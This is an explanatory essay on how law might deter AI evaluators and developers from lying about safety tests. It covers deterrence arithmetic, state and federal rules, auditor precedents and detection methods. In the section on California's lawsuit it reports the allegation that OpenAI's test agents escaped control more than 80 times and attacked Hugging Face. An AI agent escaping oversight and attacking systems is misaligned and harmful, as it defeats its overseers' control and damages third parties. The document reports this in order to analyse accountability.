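Some penalties, such as bans and prison, work even on a firm with no money. If an evaluator earns $100,000 in profit on each of ten jobs a year, a five-year ban costs it $5 million in profit. With a one in ten chance of detection, it expects to lose $500,000 by lying. The ban would also have to apply to the people responsible, or they could start a new firm. In the United States, evaluators and developers can both be imprisoned for up to five years for knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact.

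### Honest reports of weak tests

A fine for false statements would not apply to the evaluator in the hospital case, which ran the ordinary test, missed the danger and honestly reported what it had found. It also would not apply to an evaluator that tested carefully for biological risks and reported the results truthfully, when the real danger was hacking.

A ban on lying can make claims about testing worth paying for, though someone still has to choose the right test. A developer or insurer that pays $200,000 extra for the thorough test can be more confident of getting it. If a regulator required that test, the evaluator would have to run it, admit that it hadn't, or lie.

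Misleading reports fall between these cases. An evaluator might run 400 attacks, of which 60 succeed, and describe only 40 of the attacks that failed. Every sentence in the report would be true, but the reader would be left with a false belief, which is why most of the relevant laws ban "misleading" statements as well as false ones.

Conclusions such as "the risk is low" are harder to police because they are opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about opinions in offering documents, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer. An evaluator that called a model safe without testing it would be in much the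 same position. The distinction is sensible for AI too, since a regulator can check whether a test took place but often can't tell whether a forecast was reasonable.

### Whom the current rules reach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the most direct attempt to punish false claims about AI safety. It forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

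A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely but carelessly repeats a wrong test result could therefore still be liable. In that respect the rule is closer to negligence than to fraud.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied would break the law but face no fine under the Act. Large developers must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, so a developer that invented an outside test would break the law. The ban doesn't cover evaluators, so an evaluator that invented a test for its client would not break the law.

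By Becker's formula, a $1 million fine with a one in ten chance of detection deters only gains below $100,000. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, but that would also have been far too little. The attorney general might count each misleading statement as a separate violation, but the Act doesn't explain how to count violations.

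New York's RAISE Act also bans false statements by developers. As the governor first signed it in December 2025, it barred them from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, according to National Law Review. As amended in March 2026, its ban on false or misleading statements applies to frontier developers of every size, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the attorney general's power to sue covers large ones, as Government Technology describes it. Neither version was written for evaluators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

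| Rule | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Does it reach evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a safety framework | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | False or misleading statements by frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| AB 1405 (California, from 2029) | Breaches of the rules for AI auditors | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Yes, for covered audits |
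| California's Unfair Competition Law | "Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices | $2,500 per violation | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | "Unfair or deceptive" practices | Usually no fine for a first offence, then about $53,000 per violation of an order | Yes, if they are run for profit |
| Federal securities law | Untrue or misleading statements of material fact to investors | About $1.2 million per violation by a firm, or its gain if larger | Sometimes |
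| EU AI Act | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" given to authorities or notified bodies on request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | Mainly notified bodies |

AB 1405 is the only one of these laws written for auditors. According to the Mondaq summary, each audit report must describe its scope, results and limitations and include a signed and dated statement of compliance. The signature makes a false report easier to prove. Only a state agency and the attorney general can enforce the law, so patients can't sue under it. A referral could lead to a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation. Losing the registration would be a heavier penalty for a firm that depends on audits for its income, but it would have little effect on an evaluator whose capability tests need no registration.

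The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against deceptive safety claims even if no AI statute applies. But its main statute covers companies that operate for their own profit or their members', so a charity such as METR is probably outside it. The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company disobeys, so the threat of a fine does little to deter a first false claim.

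Securities law becomes more important as developers sell shares to the public. The SEC doesn't have to prove that any investor relied on a false statement or lost money, though private investors generally do. If a developer's prospectus cited a safety test that the developer knew no one had run, the SEC could sue the developer and any evaluator that knowingly or recklessly helped. Congress restored the SEC's power to sue those who assist in securities fraud in 1995, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Bank of Denver*.

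Only the EU's penalties are in proportion to the size of the largest developers. Besides the fines in the table, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to its requests. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter misleading answers that would gain it $150 million if the chance of detection were one in ten. These fines don't cover misleading statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

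Notified bodies that breach their main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but for small firms the cap is the lower of the two. A notified body with €5 million in turnover could be fined no more than €150,000. If lying saved it €200,000, the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, though the threat of losing its designation might.

### Claims about AI testing that reached the authorities

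The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this, reading the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. No court has ruled on the allegation. The episode shows how a dispute over whether a statement is false can turn into one over the meaning of a document that the developer wrote and can rewrite, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

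California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. The case concerns both the attack on Hugging Face and what OpenAI told people about its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran "under strict control and with constant oversight", while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

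OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting misleading communications instead can produce a much larger total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal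 court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Like Becker's formula, this remedy is based on the gain, but it doesn't multiply the gain to account for undetected lies.

The FTC's inquiry is at an earlier stage. An official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September, and two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and that the agency plans to send demands to "third party AI organizations" later. Curi's source did not name those organisations, so it is unclear whether they include evaluators. The agency has not announced charges against either company over these incidents.

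Other states have sued over consumer products. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of hiding safety warnings about ChatGPT and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Another group of states sued under consumer protection laws in October. These cases are also undecided.

#### AI washing

Regulators have finished several smaller cases about "AI washing", or exaggerating what a product's AI does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 over claims about their use of AI, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to show that clients had lost money. According to its order, Delphia conceded after a routine examination in 2021 that it had not used clients' data as advertised, but kept making similar claims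 until 2023.

Two other cases concerned test results:

- Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises hospital patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024 by promising clearer disclosure, with no fine.
- Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% on general text. The company's 2025 settlement requires it to have evidence for such claims and keep it, but it paid no fine.

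These outcomes stop a particular false claim but don't deter other companies from making similar ones. Neither developer had to give up what it gained from its claim.

#### Certifiers that skipped the checks

The closest precedents for an evaluator that reports a test it never ran come from privacy seals, badges that tell visitors a website handles their data properly. TRUSTe sold such seals and promised to review each site every year, but the FTC alleged that it skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000. That is less than $200 per skipped review, probably less than a review costs, so the payment would not have deterred the company even if it had known it would be caught.

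ControlScan, another seller of seals, settled similar charges in 2010. The FTC obtained a $750,000 judgment against the company but suspended it because the company couldn't pay, while its founder gave up $102,000. A small certifier can thus be judgment-proof against even a modest penalty.

### Auditors punished without proof of loss

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects audit firms and can punish them for breaking auditing standards even if the accounts were accurate and no investor lost money. The original statute allowed fines on firms of up to $2 million per violation, or $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent, and the limits have risen with inflation.

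In 2007 the board fined Deloitte $1 million over its audit of the drug company Ligand Pharmaceuticals, its first penalty against one of the four largest firms. Deloitte's Brazilian affiliate paid $8 million in 2016 and admitted that it had issued false audit reports, altered its papers before an inspection and lied to investigators.

The SEC's 2024 case against BF Borgers, a small Colorado audit firm with hundreds of public companies as clients, is the closest parallel to a faked safety test. The SEC found that staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. This work was used in more than 1,500 filings. The firm paid $12 million, its owner paid $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from auditing public companies. The firm's fine came to less than $8,000 per filing, so the ban was probably the more serious punishment.

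The PCAOB can also punish audits that are honest but poor, which a ban on false statements wouldn't cover. It can do so because its inspectors can check the audit's working papers against written auditing standards. An inspector who found that an AI evaluator had honestly run a shallow test would have no comparable standard to apply.

### Catching an evaluator that lies

Halving the chance of detecting a false claim doubles the fine needed to deter it, so detection matters as much as the size of the fine. Regulators can raise the chance of detection.

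Records are the easiest evidence to check. AB 1405 will require auditors to keep reports and supporting documents for ten years. When developers redact anything, SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer's systems also log how many tokens each customer uses, and the evaluator doesn't control those logs. If an evaluator reported thousands of attempted attacks but the logs showed almost no use of the model, an investigator would know the report was false without running any tests. The developer is best placed to see this evidence but has little reason to volunteer it when the report is favourable.

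A regulator could also repeat a sample of tests. If it repeated one thorough test in ten, at $200,000 each, the average cost would be $20,000 per evaluation, far less than the $1 million of harm that the thorough test prevents in the hospital case. But results vary by chance. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed all 40 hacking tasks, and a repeat shows that the model succeeds one time in ten. An honest test would produce 40 failures only about 1.5% of the time, so the report would be highly suspicious. If the evaluator had reported two successes where four were expected, the difference could easily be due to chance. The developer would also have to keep the tested version available and let the regulator use it.

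Whistleblowers can reveal false claims that the records don't show. If five people know that nobody ran the test, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of detection is about 23%, and the fine needed falls from $2 million to about $900,000. SB 53 protects a developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it bars contracts that stop them from reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Legislators removed contractors from this protection. An outside evaluator who discovers that a developer lied about its tests may therefore have less legal protection than the developer's own staff, and may also have signed a confidentiality agreement.

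California's general whistleblower law protects an evaluator's employees if they report suspected violations to the government, but neither SB 53 nor AB 1405 offers them a financial reward. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If it collected $2 million, an informant would receive $200,000 to $600,000, which might persuade someone to risk a career in a field with few employers.

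Spot inspections work only if the firms being inspected don't know which work will be checked. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly because former partners had obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, and staff had used them to revise their audit papers. AI evaluators could predict inspections more easily than auditors can, because a regulator would probably examine the tests of the few most capable models each year.

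There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that faced inspection with others that didn't. In a 2016 paper, he found that those facing inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also managed their earnings less, which suggests that the audits were better and not just more cautious.

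Any inspector of AI evaluators would need access to the evaluators' files, the developers' records and unreleased models. California's experience with OpenAI suggests that requests alone may not be enough. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to learn what happened in 80 incidents that a developer has already admitted, it would struggle much more to detect that an evaluator had faked a test.
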